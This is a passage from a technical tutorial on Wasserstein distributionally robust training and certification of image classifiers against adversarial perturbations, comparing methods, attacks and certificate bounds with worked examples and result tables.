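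In the earlier example with loss z², L_z is 2 and the best penalty for ρ = 0.04 was γ = 6, so the penalized loss has curvature 2 − 12 = −10. With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent from z0 = 1 moves to 1.1, 1.15 and then 1.175, halving the distance to the maximum at 1.2 with each step.

Networks with ReLU units do not have this property. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and no finite L_z exists. If the loss is a single ReLU, γ is 1 and the training point is z0 = −0.1, the gradient at z0 is zero. Gradient ascent therefore stays at z0 and returns a penalised loss of 0, although z = 0.4 would give 0.4 − 0.5² = 0.15. The same failure occurs for any γ, however large, when the ascent starts between −1/(4γ) and 0.

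Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth units instead, such as sigmoids or exponential linear units (ELUs). An ELU outputs z when z is positive and e^z − 1 when it is negative. Its slope changes at a rate of at most 1, so any γ above 1/2 is enough in the one-unit example. With γ = 1, the climb from −0.1 now reaches the maximum at 0.4.

### What the convergence theorem promises

Suppose that the loss is smooth in both the image and the weights, that γ exceeds L_z/2, and that every climb ends within ν of the maximum. Let F(θ) be the average surrogate. With a suitable constant learning rate, Sinha and colleagues prove a bound that for squared distance becomes

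average over T rounds of E‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ σ√(8 L_φ Δ / T) + 2 L_θz² ν / (2γ − L_z).

Here Δ is how far F starts above its minimum, and σ² bounds the variance of single-example gradients. L_θz is the maximum rate at which the weight gradient changes as the image changes, and L_φ bounds how fast the gradient of F changes with the weights.

Quadrupling the number of rounds T halves the first term, the usual rate for training on a non-convex loss. The second term does not shrink with T, so inaccurate climbs leave a lasting error, which grows as γ decreases towards L_z/2. The theorem guarantees a small gradient, so training reaches a nearly flat part of F, but F may still be well above its minimum there unless the loss is convex in the weights.

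The smoothness constants also have to hold for every setting of the weights. Multilayer networks do not meet this condition exactly, because larger weights increase the curvature of the loss and the theorem places no limit on the weights. The result is better read as an explanation of why training tends to behave well at large γ than as a guarantee for a particular network.

### The original experiments

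Sinha and colleagues first trained a tiny network to separate points near the centre of a plane from points farther out. The correct boundary is a circle. With ELUs and γ = 2, penalised training produced a boundary that was symmetric in all directions. With ReLUs the boundary was lopsided, as one would expect if the inner gradient ascent sometimes fails.

Their main test used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network with ELUs. They set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the mean Euclidean length of an image (9.21). With this γ, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They compared the result with ordinary training and three pointwise methods, including the one from Mądry and colleagues. For the pointwise methods, they set the limit ε to the square root of the achieved radius.

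Every method classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. Under attack, all the adversarial methods beat ordinary training, and penalised training did best. The attacks included changes limited in Euclidean length and changes limited in their largest effect on any one pixel. When Sinha and colleagues altered a handwritten 8 until each network misread it, the network from penalised training misread it only when the image looked like a 3 to a human.

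They then halved γ to about 0.18. Strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the methods became harder to tell apart. They also compared penalised training with pointwise methods trained against a limit on the largest pixel change. With a large training budget, penalised training was better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, but worse against large attacks, especially those that limit the largest pixel change.

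The choice of transport cost partly explains that defeat, since penalised training had used Euclidean distance. The squared largest pixel change would match the attack, but this cost adds no downward curvature in directions that don't alter the largest change. The concavity argument then fails, and Sinha and colleagues had to use a heuristic instead. They also acknowledge that, more generally, their method is a heuristic at small γ.

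### An adversary that barely moves

The main objection to the theory is that a penalty large enough to guarantee strong concavity allows the adversary almost no perturbation. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that adversarial training then becomes close to ordinary training.

A short calculation supports them. At the top of the climb the two terms in step 2 cancel, so the image has moved by

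‖ẑ − z0‖ = ‖∇_z ℓ(θ; ẑ)‖ / (2γ).

If γ is above L_z/2, this distance is less than the length of the gradient divided by L_z, which is the shortest distance over which the gradient could fall to zero. The theorem's adversary therefore stays so close to the original image that the loss can curve only slightly between them.

A usable bound on L_z is also hard to get. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues point out that even computing how fast a network's output can change is NP-hard, and that loose bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, are on the order of a million. Bounding how fast the gradient can change is usually harder. If γ had to be a million, a loss gradient of length 100 would move an image by only 0.00005.

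The objection applies more strongly to the guarantee than to the method as people use it. Sinha and colleagues chose a moderate γ rather than deriving it from a proved bound on L_z, and checked the curvature at the training images, which is a much weaker requirement. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also find that plain penalised training at a moderate γ makes a network far more robust than ordinary training does. But at such values the penalised loss may have several peaks, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

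### How independent climbs waste transport

When there are several peaks, each climb ends at the one its starting point leads to. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show that the climbs can then be inefficient as a group. A set of moves is cyclically monotone if reassigning the end points among the examples cannot lower the total squared distance. In the earlier brightness example, the plan that brightened only the darkest image was not cyclically monotone, since it cost 3 and another plan with the same result cost 1. The difference of 2 is the Monge gap, which is the average cost of the actual moves minus the transport cost between the original and moved distributions.

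An adversary that finds the maximum has a Monge gap of zero. If the gap is positive, another set of moves would have produced the same moved distribution, with the same average loss and a smaller transport penalty. The adversary's penalised loss is therefore below the maximum by at least γ times the gap.

For one-dimensional data, climbs with small enough steps never cross, so the gap is always zero. The gap can be positive in two dimensions, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues show with an example where γ = 3 and the loss has two long hills, one 200 high around (6, 2) and the other 500 high around (−6, −2). The climb from (−1, 1) ends on the lower hill at (2.17, 1.98), and the climb from (1, −1) ends on the higher one at (−3.96, −2.00). The table compares the results of keeping these end points, swapping them, and sending both examples to the higher hill.

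| Assignment of end points | Average loss | Average transport cost | Loss minus 3 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each example keeps its own | 313.7 | 18.31 | 258.8 |
| The examples exchange them | 313.7 | 14.01 | 271.7 |
| Both go to the higher hill | 468.5 | 21.68 | 403.5 |

The exchange removes the waste and gains about 13. Sending both examples to the higher hill gains about 145, even though it requires more transport. So most of the shortfall in this example comes from a climb that got stuck on the lower hill, and the Monge gap measures only a small part of it.

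### Two repairs

The first repair, multi-start particle ascent, takes a few ascent steps from each image in a batch and collects the moved images into a pool. It then restarts each image's ascent from the pool member that gives that image the highest penalised loss. After several rounds, a final reassignment ensures that no image would have a higher penalised loss at another's end point, which also makes the moves cyclically monotone. Every round compares all pairs in the batch, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the batch size. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the method comes arbitrarily close to the true maximum for any positive γ as the batch grows, provided that the samples come from a distribution with positive density everywhere. For images with thousands of pixels, the necessary batch could be impossibly large.

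The second repair replaces the separate climbs with one map that moves every image. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function (or, where that function has a kink, one of its subgradients). The output of an input-convex neural network is always a convex function of its input, so the network's gradient can serve as the adversary's map. Training alternates between changing this map to raise the average penalised loss and changing the classifier to lower it.

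Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both repairs on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on clean images for 200 epochs, then continued with each adversarial method for 50 more, using γ = 30. They evaluated the networks with the usual projected gradient attack and with AutoAttack, both of which could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. AutoAttack is a fixed collection of stronger attacks. It includes a random search that doesn't use gradients, so a network can't appear robust merely because its gradients are a poor guide for finding attacks.

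| Training method | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient attack | AutoAttack | Running time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | not given |
| Plain penalised | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Pointwise, ε = 0.5 | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Multi-start | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| Convex-network map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

Plain penalised training does slightly worse than pointwise training here and takes twice as long. The weaker result is unsurprising because the attacks limit the change to each image separately, and pointwise training uses exactly that limit. Both repairs still beat pointwise training and lose less clean accuracy, but they take about three times as long as plain penalised training and five to six times as long as pointwise training. These ratios are more reliable than the absolute running times, which the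 paper's main text gives as totals for training and its appendix gives as times per epoch. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not aim for record robustness and left out the additional techniques that the strongest robust classifiers use.

### Whether less waste explains the gains

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues attribute these gains to better transport, noting that the two most robust methods also have the two smallest Monge gaps. Their own results make this doubtful. On CIFAR-10, plain penalised training has an estimated gap of about 0.0008, which, multiplied by γ = 30, is a shortfall of only 0.024 in the penalised loss. Another method, which spreads particles around each image, has a gap seven times as large but is more accurate under AutoAttack, at 50.37%.

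The distances between images support the same conclusion. Exchanging end points can reduce the total transport penalty only if some image has moved at least half the distance to its nearest neighbour. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. If two images differ by just 0.1 in each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 5.5 apart. Moving half that distance would incur a penalty of 30 × 2.77², or about 230, far more than the move could add to the usual cross-entropy loss. Unless the data contain near-duplicates, independent climbs at γ = 30 should add almost no unnecessary transport, and the multi-start method should rarely need to reassign an image.

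Cyclical monotonicity is not sufficient either. The convex-network map has it by construction, whatever its size, but when Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues reduced the rank of one component from 512 to 16, accuracy under the projected gradient attack fell to 47.56%, below that of plain penalised training. They also report a one-dimensional regression problem in which independent climbs cannot use more transport than necessary, and the multi-start method still did better.

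More likely, the new adversaries find higher peaks, or at least more useful training examples, for reasons only loosely related to waste. On CIFAR-10, the multi-start method also took 30 climbing steps, compared with 20 for the plain method, and used a different rule for the step size. The step size was tuned for each method, so these differences may not explain the whole gap in results. A comparison with equal steps and no reassignment would help settle the question.

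### Setting the radius directly

Another objection to penalised training is that a fixed penalty γ may be optimal for some radius, but nothing ensures that it is close to optimal for the radius one wants. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They fix the radius instead and use a first-order approximation to work out how to allocate the perturbation budget it sets.

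Let δ be the limit on the root-mean-square displacement, so that δ = √ρ. For small δ, the worst average loss is approximately

E_P0[ℓ(θ; Z)] + δΥ, where Υ = (E_P0[‖∇_x ℓ‖_*²])^{1/2}

and ‖·‖_* is the dual of the norm that measures displacement. Each image moves in the direction that raises its loss fastest, by a distance of δ‖∇_x ℓ‖_*/Υ. Images with steep losses therefore move farther, and the root-mean-square displacement is exactly δ. In the example with loss z² and δ = 0.2, Υ is 2, so the approximation gives a worst average loss of 1.4. The exact value was 1.44.

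Υ depends on the whole training set and changes whenever the weights do, so Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the data before each batch. They give the batch a budget in proportion to the steepness of its losses and use it to move the images in 20 small steps. They choose the moves with a loss that is flat for images the network already gets wrong, since moving these would waste the budget.

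They used the method to fine-tune five CIFAR-10 classifiers that already resisted pointwise attacks, for at most 20 epochs each. The limit on displacement was 8/255, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. Accuracy under a distributional attack rose for all five, by 1.15 to 9.66 percentage points. Accuracy under a pointwise attack rose by two to three points for the two networks previously trained only on CIFAR-10, but fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the three also trained on extra images. Clean accuracy fell for all five, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. The gains are useful for so little training, but the test attack was closely related to the training attack, and they reported no AutoAttack results for the fine-tuned networks.

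### Adding noise to the adversary

Entropic methods give up the single worst point and let the adversary choose a spread of points around each example. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, replace the Wasserstein distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term with weight τ to the transport cost. For each z0, the adversary then draws z from a density proportional to

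exp{ [ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z0)] / (γτ) }.

Points with a high penalised loss are the most likely, but others remain possible. As τ shrinks, the density concentrates on the maximum and the method turns into ordinary penalised training. One reason to use the entropic version is that its continuous distribution is more realistic than the isolated points of a worst-case distribution built from a finite sample.

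The other motive is to avoid the concavity condition. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draws samples by adding random noise to each step of the climb, a method called Langevin dynamics. The noise lets the climb leave a low peak, and Wang proves convergence without strong concavity. But the guaranteed convergence can be extremely slow. For a loss whose values span a range B, the rate contains the factor exp(−4B/(γτ)). With γ = 20 and τ = 0.1, the values Wang used to illustrate the altered images, and B = 10, this factor is about two in a billion.

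In Wang's experiments on MNIST, the noisy method beat plain penalised training at every attack strength, with τ = 0.1 best against small attacks and τ = 1 best against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, setting τ to 0.01 improved results. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) also reports better accuracy under attack for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, but compares the Sinkhorn method with ordinary training and f-divergence methods, not with Wasserstein training. In the comparison by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, a Sinkhorn method reached 49.61% under AutoAttack, less than a percentage point above plain penalised training, and took almost five times as long to run.

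### Choosing the penalty

The effect of a given γ depends on the units of the loss and the image. Storing pixels on a scale from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every squared distance by 65,025, so γ must be divided by the same factor to leave the adversary unchanged. The 0.37 that worked for handwritten digits and the 30 used for small photographs therefore do not indicate the right value for a runway camera.

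It is easier to first choose the root-mean-square displacement the network should withstand (the radius), then search for the γ that produces it. For a fixed network, the achieved radius falls as γ rises, so one can search by bisection, raising γ if the radius is too large and lowering it if the radius is too small. Wang suggests the same search for the entropic version.

At a fixed γ, the achieved radius also tends to shrink as the network becomes more robust during training. The displacement equals the length of the gradient divided by 2γ, and training against an adversary tends to make the gradients smaller. When Sinha and colleagues applied the same penalty to networks trained by different methods, the achieved radii differed by orders of magnitude, and the network from penalised training had the smallest. A γ that suits the network at the start may be much too large by the end, so the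 relevant radius is the one measured on the finished network.

Lowering γ in stages can improve robustness. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained the convex-network map while lowering γ from 60 to 30 in five stages of ten epochs each, without resetting either network. Accuracy under AutoAttack reached 58.92%, compared with 57.71% for a constant γ of 30. A constant penalty with 50 climbing steps per batch instead of 20 reached 58.81%, so the schedule achieved about the same accuracy with much less computation.

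### Signs of a failed run

If γ is too large, the achieved radius is close to zero and the network is about as fragile as one from ordinary training. Clean accuracy will still be high, so it cannot be used to detect the problem.

An adversary that is too strong prevents the model from learning. With τ = 1 on CIFAR-10, Wang saw clean accuracy fall to 10%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. A γ that is too small can have the same effect in plain penalised training, because the adversary may alter the images until they contain nothing to learn from.

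A wide gap between a network's accuracy under a simple gradient attack and under AutoAttack suggests that training has masked the network's gradients instead of making it robust. In the CIFAR-10 comparison, this gap was 3.55 points for plain penalised training and 0.40 for the convex-network map. It reached 6.07 points when the adversary was a neural network without the convexity constraint.

Failed climbs are the hardest fault to notice, because a climb that stops too low makes the average surrogate on the training curve look better than it is. Sinha and colleagues propose computing the second derivatives of the loss at the training images. This shows whether the penalised loss is concave there, but not whether it stays concave up to the maximum, so it is also worth repeating some climbs with more steps and from several nearby starting points. If the penalised loss ends clearly higher, the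 original climbs missed the maximum.

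## Computing the certificate for a trained network

Certifying a trained network requires a penalty γ and a set of labelled examples not used in training. The weights stay fixed, and the procedure has four steps.

1. Choose γ.
2. From each held-out example z_i, climb to the highest value of ℓ(z) − γc(z, z_i). This value is the robust surrogate φ_γ(z_i).
3. Average the surrogates over the held-out examples.
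4. Add γρ, where ρ is the radius the guarantee should cover.

By the duality theorem, the sum is at least the average loss under every distribution within ρ of the held-out sample. This guarantee does not address how well the sample represents the population. Using training examples instead would give a result that is too low for new data, because training has lowered their surrogates.

### One straight line per penalty

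The climbs in step 2 do not depend on ρ, so one set of climbs gives a bound for every radius. The bound is a straight line in ρ with the average surrogate as its intercept and γ as its slope. In the running example, with loss z², standard normal data and squared distance as the cost, γ = 6 gives the line 1.2 + 6ρ. The table compares this line, and the lines for two other penalties, with the true worst average loss, (1 + √ρ)².

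| Radius ρ | True worst average loss | γ = 11: 1.1 + 11ρ | γ = 6: 1.2 + 6ρ | γ = 3.5: 1.4 + 3.5ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.44 |
| 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| 0.16 | 1.96 | 2.86 | 2.16 | 1.96 |

Each line touches the true curve at its achieved radius ρ̂ and lies above it everywhere else. In this example the gap is exactly (√ρ − √ρ̂)²/√ρ̂, so it grows slowly near ρ̂ and quickly far from it. For γ = 6, the gap is 0.05 when the root-mean-square displacement is half the achieved value and 0.2 when it is twice the achieved value. To cover a wide range of radii, one can compute several lines and use the lowest at each radius.

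Sinha and colleagues plotted such a line for their synthetic data and for handwritten digits. They had no formula for the true curve, so they traced it by solving the penalised problem on test data for many penalties. Each penalty gave one radius and one worst average loss. The line stayed above the curve and almost touched it near the achieved radius.

Two things limit what these plots prove. They omit the sampling-error term in the theorem behind the certificate. Both the line and the curve also come from gradient ascent, so if it misses the global maxima, both are too low and can still agree.

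### Climbs that stop too early

The most common error is to treat the value that gradient ascent reaches as the maximum. If the ascent stops early, the sum in step 4 may be smaller than the loss it should bound.

Suppose the climb in the running example stops after one step of size 0.05. Each point has then moved from z0 to 1.1z0, where the penalised loss is 1.21z0² − 6 × 0.01z0² = 1.15z0². The average is 1.15 instead of 1.2, so the supposed certificate becomes 1.15 + 6ρ. At ρ = 0.04 this gives 1.39, although the true worst average loss is 1.44. The supposed certificate is below the true worst average loss at every radius between 0.01 and 0.09. A second step would reduce the surrogate's error from 0.05 to 0.0125, and each further step would divide it by four again.

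If the penalised loss is strongly concave, there is an exact way to allow for the unfinished part of the climb. Write h(z) = ℓ(z) − γc(z, z0), and suppose that h curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. If the climb stopped at ẑ, then for every z

h(z) ≤ h(ẑ) + ∇h(ẑ)·(z − ẑ) − (μ/2)‖z − ẑ‖².

The right side is largest at z = ẑ + ∇h(ẑ)/μ, which gives

φ_γ(z0) ≤ h(ẑ) + ‖∇h(ẑ)‖² / (2μ).

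The correction is therefore the squared length of the final gradient divided by 2μ. In the example, μ is 10. After one step from z0 = 1, the gradient is 2.2 − 1.2 = 1, so the correction is 1/20 = 0.05 and the corrected surrogate is 1.2. This value is exact because the penalised loss is quadratic. For other losses, the corrected value is usually somewhat too high, which keeps the certificate valid. The correction adds negligible computation because the climb already uses the gradient.

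Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the best point may lie on the edge of the permitted range. The gradient doesn't shrink to zero there, so the correction stays large however long gradient ascent runs. Maximising the same quadratic over permitted images only gives a tighter correction, and this can be done separately for each pixel value.

An unfinished climb is still useful as an attack. When the radius is set to the average transport cost of the moved examples, the transport terms cancel, and the sum in step 4 equals the average loss on those examples. The moved examples form a distribution inside the ball, so their average loss is a lower bound on the worst case. Certifying the same number as an upper bound requires a proof that the climbs reached their maxima.

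### Checking the curvature

The correction is only as reliable as the value of μ. For squared Euclidean distance, μ = 2γ − L_z is valid if L_z is a proven upper bound on how fast the gradient of the loss can change. For large networks, proven bounds tend to be far too large to use. Sinha and colleagues propose checking the curvature at the training images, but this check is only approximate.

Such a check can miss a peak. Suppose an example sits at z0 = 0, the loss is zero up to z = 1 and then rises smoothly to 10 at z = 2, and γ is 1. The penalised loss has curvature −2 at z0, so it passes the check. Its gradient there is zero, so the climb stays at z0 and the correction adds nothing. The computed surrogate is therefore 0, even though the penalised loss at z = 2 is 10 − 2² = 6.

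If the loss always lies between 0 and M, however, concavity has to be proved only within a distance √(M/γ) of the example, because the penalty for a longer move exceeds any possible increase in the loss. With M = 10 and γ = 30, this distance is about 0.58. The region still has thousands of dimensions, so testing more points inside it makes a hidden peak less likely but doesn't rule one out.

The surrogate can't exceed the highest possible loss, M, so M is a valid, though crude, upper bound for examples without a proof. If 2% of the examples need this bound and M is 10, the average rises by at most 0.2. For an accurate classifier, that may be more than the rest of the certificate, but leaving the difficult examples out would make the result invalid.

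### Lipschitz bounds and gradient estimates

A Lipschitz bound avoids the search altogether. If the loss never changes by more than K times the distance moved, the average loss can rise by at most K times the average distance. The average distance is at most the root-mean-square distance √ρ, so

worst average loss ≤ ordinary average loss + K√ρ.

The loss z² gets steeper without limit, so no finite K exists and the bound is infinite. Restricting z to [−4, 4], which contains nearly all the data, gives K = 8. At ρ = 0.04 the bound is then about 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6, compared with a true value of 1.44. The steepest parts of the range determine K, although little of the data lies there.

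The gradient estimate is the first-order approximation that Bai and colleagues use in training. Its rate is the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* that this rate is the initial slope of the worst average loss against √ρ, and they propose it as a simple measure of a neural network's robustness. Computing the rate requires a differentiable loss and one gradient per example.

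In the running example at ρ = 0.04, the gradient estimate is 1.40 and the true worst average loss is 1.44, so the estimate is not an upper bound. The certificate line and the gradient estimate are both tangents to the worst average loss, the first taken in ρ and the second in √ρ. The worst average loss is concave in ρ, so the certificate line lies above it. In this example it equals (1 + √ρ)², which is convex in √ρ, so the gradient estimate, which is the tangent at zero, lies below it.

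With other losses the estimate can be too high. For example, with the loss tanh(z), all the data at zero and √ρ = 1, the estimate is 1, but the worst average loss is tanh(1), about 0.76. The theorem gives the rate only in the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, so it doesn't show whether a particular radius is small enough for the estimate to be accurate.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* turns this estimate into fast bounds on accuracy under attack. Let V be the average loss on all images, W the average loss on misclassified images, and Υ the rate from the gradient estimate. The estimated share of accuracy that survives an attack with root-mean-square displacement δ is

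(W − V − δΥ) / (W − V).

If W is 2.5, V is 0.5 and δΥ is 0.5, three quarters of the accuracy remains. Computing the bounds took 0.2 to 1.5 seconds per hundred images, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took 3 to 40 minutes.

These bounds are asymptotic, and their derivation also assumes that attacks rarely succeed. At a pointwise limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, where attacks often succeed, the computed lower bound for some networks was higher than their accuracy under an actual attack, which is impossible for a valid lower bound. The formula is useful for quickly comparing networks at small radii, but it doesn't certify any of them.

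### The concave certificate

In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) derives an upper bound that requires neither a gradient nor a finite Lipschitz constant. Here is the construction in terms of transport cost.

1. For each example, find the most that the loss can rise through a move with transport cost at most t.
2. For each t, take the largest of these rises over the whole sample.
3. Draw the lowest concave curve that never falls below the result.

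The average loss can rise over the ball by at most the height of this curve at ρ. Each move raises the loss by at most the height of the curve at that move's transport cost. Because the curve is concave, the average of these heights is at most the height at the average transport cost, and that average cost is at most ρ.

In the running example, the loss at a point z can rise by 2|z|√t + t. The bound is infinite for a normal distribution because |z| has no maximum. In a sample of a thousand points, the largest |z| might be 3.3. If the sample's average loss is 1, the bound at ρ = 0.04 is 1 + 2 × 3.3 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 2.36, compared with a true value of 1.44.

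Writing the bound in dual form shows where it loses precision. For a sample z_1, …, z_n, it equals

average loss + min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + max over i of [φ_γ(z_i) − ℓ(z_i)] }.

The exact answer uses an average over i instead of the maximum. The concave certificate is therefore never tighter than the best certificate line, and one unusually sensitive example can make it much looser. Chu also gives a lower bound that averages over examples. In the running example this bound is about 1.36, the same as the pointwise adversary's result.

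Finding the largest rise exactly is as hard as the original search, so for neural networks Chu introduces a further relaxation, the adversarial score. A layer's score is a concave function that bounds how far the layer's output can move when its input moves a given distance. For two layers in sequence, the bound from the first layer becomes the input to the second layer's score. This replaces the search over images with a layer-by-layer calculation, similar to multiplying Lipschitz constants.

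The score is tighter than a Lipschitz bound when a layer saturates. Tanh has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the Lipschitz bound for an input shift of 4 is an output shift of 4. Tanh's output always lies between −1 and 1, and the score gives a limit of 2 tanh(2), or about 1.93. For an input shift of 0.1, the two limits are almost equal. The score equals the Lipschitz bound for linear layers, ReLU units and cross-entropy, so it is no tighter for a plain ReLU classifier. For squared loss, the score is infinite even when the underlying concave certificate is finite. Capping the loss makes the score finite.

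Chu tested the score on 1,000 random points in Madrid's road network. A small tanh network predicted the travel time to the city centre from two coordinates, with absolute error as the loss. For budgets up to 0.001, the score was tighter than the Lipschitz bound, and it fluctuated less during training than the gradient estimate. Chu compared these three quantities only with one another, so the experiment doesn't show how close any of them was to the worst average loss. A camera network with thousands of inputs would also be a much harder test than a network with two. Chu's other experiment, on handwritten digits, measured the gap between training and test accuracy for networks of different widths and depths. The gap did not grow sharply with size, but it doesn't show how tight a certificate is.

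### Attacks bound the answer from the other side

An attack produces one distribution inside the ball, so its average loss is a lower bound on the worst average loss, and its accuracy is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. If a certificate and an attack use the same loss, sample and radius, the true worst-case value lies between their bounds, and an attack loss above the certified bound means the certificate is wrong.

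*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* measured this for classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that resist pointwise attacks. The table shows their average accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first results column is for image changes measured by the largest change to any pixel value (ℓ∞), and the second is for changes measured by Euclidean distance (ℓ2).

| Attack | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 1/2 |
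|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Distributional, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| Distributional, score margin | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Distributional, rectified score margin | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The score margin compares the network's score for the true class with its highest score for a wrong class. The rectified version, which Bai and colleagues later used to choose moves in fine-tuning, is flat for images the network already misclassifies. The other two losses keep increasing as the errors on such images grow. A distributional adversary can do everything a pointwise one can, yet with the score margin the distributional attack did less damage in both columns, which shows that a weak attack can make a network look far more robust than it is.

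Bai and colleagues attacked five RobustBench networks at 8/255 before fine-tuning them and found accuracy 14 to 18 percentage points lower under the distributional attack than under the pointwise attack. Networks that resist pointwise attacks better don't have a smaller gap. The network that did best under both kinds of attack had 70.92% accuracy under the pointwise attack and 53.16% under the distributional one.

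More recent measurements show the networks to be much less robust. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, noticed that earlier attacks move all of each image's probability to a single new point. To cause as many errors as possible, an adversary should instead find the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified one, use the budget on the shortest distances first, and move only part of the last image's probability if the budget won't cover all of it.

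Suppose ten equally likely images have distances to the nearest error of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. A pointwise adversary with a limit of 3 can cause errors on the first four, leaving 60% accuracy. For a distributional adversary with a root-mean-square limit of 3, the squared distances can total 10 × 3² = 90. Causing errors on the images at distances 1 to 5 uses 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25 = 55. The remaining 35 is enough to move 35/36 of the probability of the image at distance 6, so accuracy falls to about 30%.

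For a real network nobody knows these distances exactly, so Le and colleagues search for nearby errors. From each image, the search follows the gradient towards several of the most likely wrong classes. When it crosses into an error, it repeatedly halves the last step to find a point close to the boundary. A linear programme then allocates the budget among the points found. The table gives results for one ResNet-18 per dataset. The limit is again on the largest pixel change, and is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The distributional attacks use order 2.

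| Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.59% | 65.45% | 52.92% |
| Pointwise, AutoAttack | 55.54% | 27.68% | 25.26% |
| Earlier distributional attack | 46.71% | 14.52% | 15.26% |
| Earlier attack, wider search and optimised budget | 31.42% | 8.14% | 8.29% |
| New search and optimised budget | 25.19% | 4.09% | 2.65% |

The earlier attack overestimated the CIFAR-10 network's worst-case accuracy by more than 21 percentage points. The new search gave mean accuracies of 29.52% over ten CIFAR-10 networks, 9.08% over four CIFAR-100 networks and 17.71% over four ImageNet networks. The search may miss closer errors, so the true worst-case accuracies could be even lower. Current evidence suggests that the earlier paper's 45.46% average reflects the weakness of the first distributional attack.

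The same calculation can give a certificate if one has proved, for each image, a distance within which no error exists. Using these shorter distances can only raise the calculated error rate. In the ten-image example, suppose a verifier proves distances of 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8. The calculation then gives an accuracy of about 20%, which is a lower bound on the true 30%. For classification error, this approach replaces maximising the penalised loss with verifying each image, which is also hard but has established tools.

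### When the certified loss is not the error rate

Most certificates bound cross-entropy, because it is smooth enough to maximize by gradient ascent. Le and colleagues show that the cross-entropy of a misclassified image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case average cross-entropy is at most B, the worst-case error rate is therefore at most B/0.69. A certificate of 0.2 limits the error rate to 29%, but a certificate above 0.69 does not limit it.

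A network with a better certified cross-entropy can be much less accurate. With ten classes, a network can classify every image correctly while scoring the true class only slightly above the nine others. Its loss is close to log 10, or about 2.30. Another network can misclassify every image by scoring one wrong class slightly above the true one, with the other eight far lower. Its loss is close to log 2, or about 0.69. If neither network's scores change when the images move, these losses hold over the whole ball, so the second network has the lower certified loss.

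Le and colleagues prove that this can happen at every positive radius and for many standard losses. In effect, the only losses that always rank networks by worst-case error are rescaled versions of the error rate, possibly with a constant added for each label. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks whose order under their attack depended on whether they were compared by cross-entropy or error rate. A lower cross-entropy certificate is therefore not in itself evidence of a lower worst-case error rate, though these results don't invalidate the certificate.

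### Judging a reported certificate

A published certificate should contain enough information to answer these questions.

1. What do the radius and cost measure? The radius may limit the average squared distance or its square root. Results for Euclidean distance and for the largest pixel change aren't comparable without conversion.
2. What does the loss bound mean in practice? A bound of 400 on squared pixel error permits a root-mean-square error of 20 pixels. For a loss with a known maximum, a certificate near that maximum is almost empty.
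3. Is there a proof that each climb found its maximum, or an upper bound on what it missed? More steps and restarts are useful evidence, but they prove nothing about peaks the search never reached.
4. How did the calculation treat examples that failed the curvature check? If it ignored them or used the value from an ordinary climb, the average is not a proved bound.
5. What is the achieved radius? The line is tight there, so a certificate for a much larger or smaller radius may say more about the choice of γ than about the network.
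6. Did the examples come from held-out data, and does the bound include sampling error? Without that term, the guarantee is about distributions near the sample.
7. How strong is the best attack at the same radius, on the same examples and with the same loss? A distributional attack that does less damage than a pointwise attack of the same size has failed and can't confirm that a certificate is tight.

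## From a finite sample to the true distribution

A certificate computed on 10,000 held-out images bounds the average loss on distributions near that sample. A deployed landing system will receive images from the reference distribution P0 that produced the sample, or from a distribution that has moved away from P0. Sampling error is the difference between the sample and P0, and deployment shift is the difference between P0 and the images the system receives in use.

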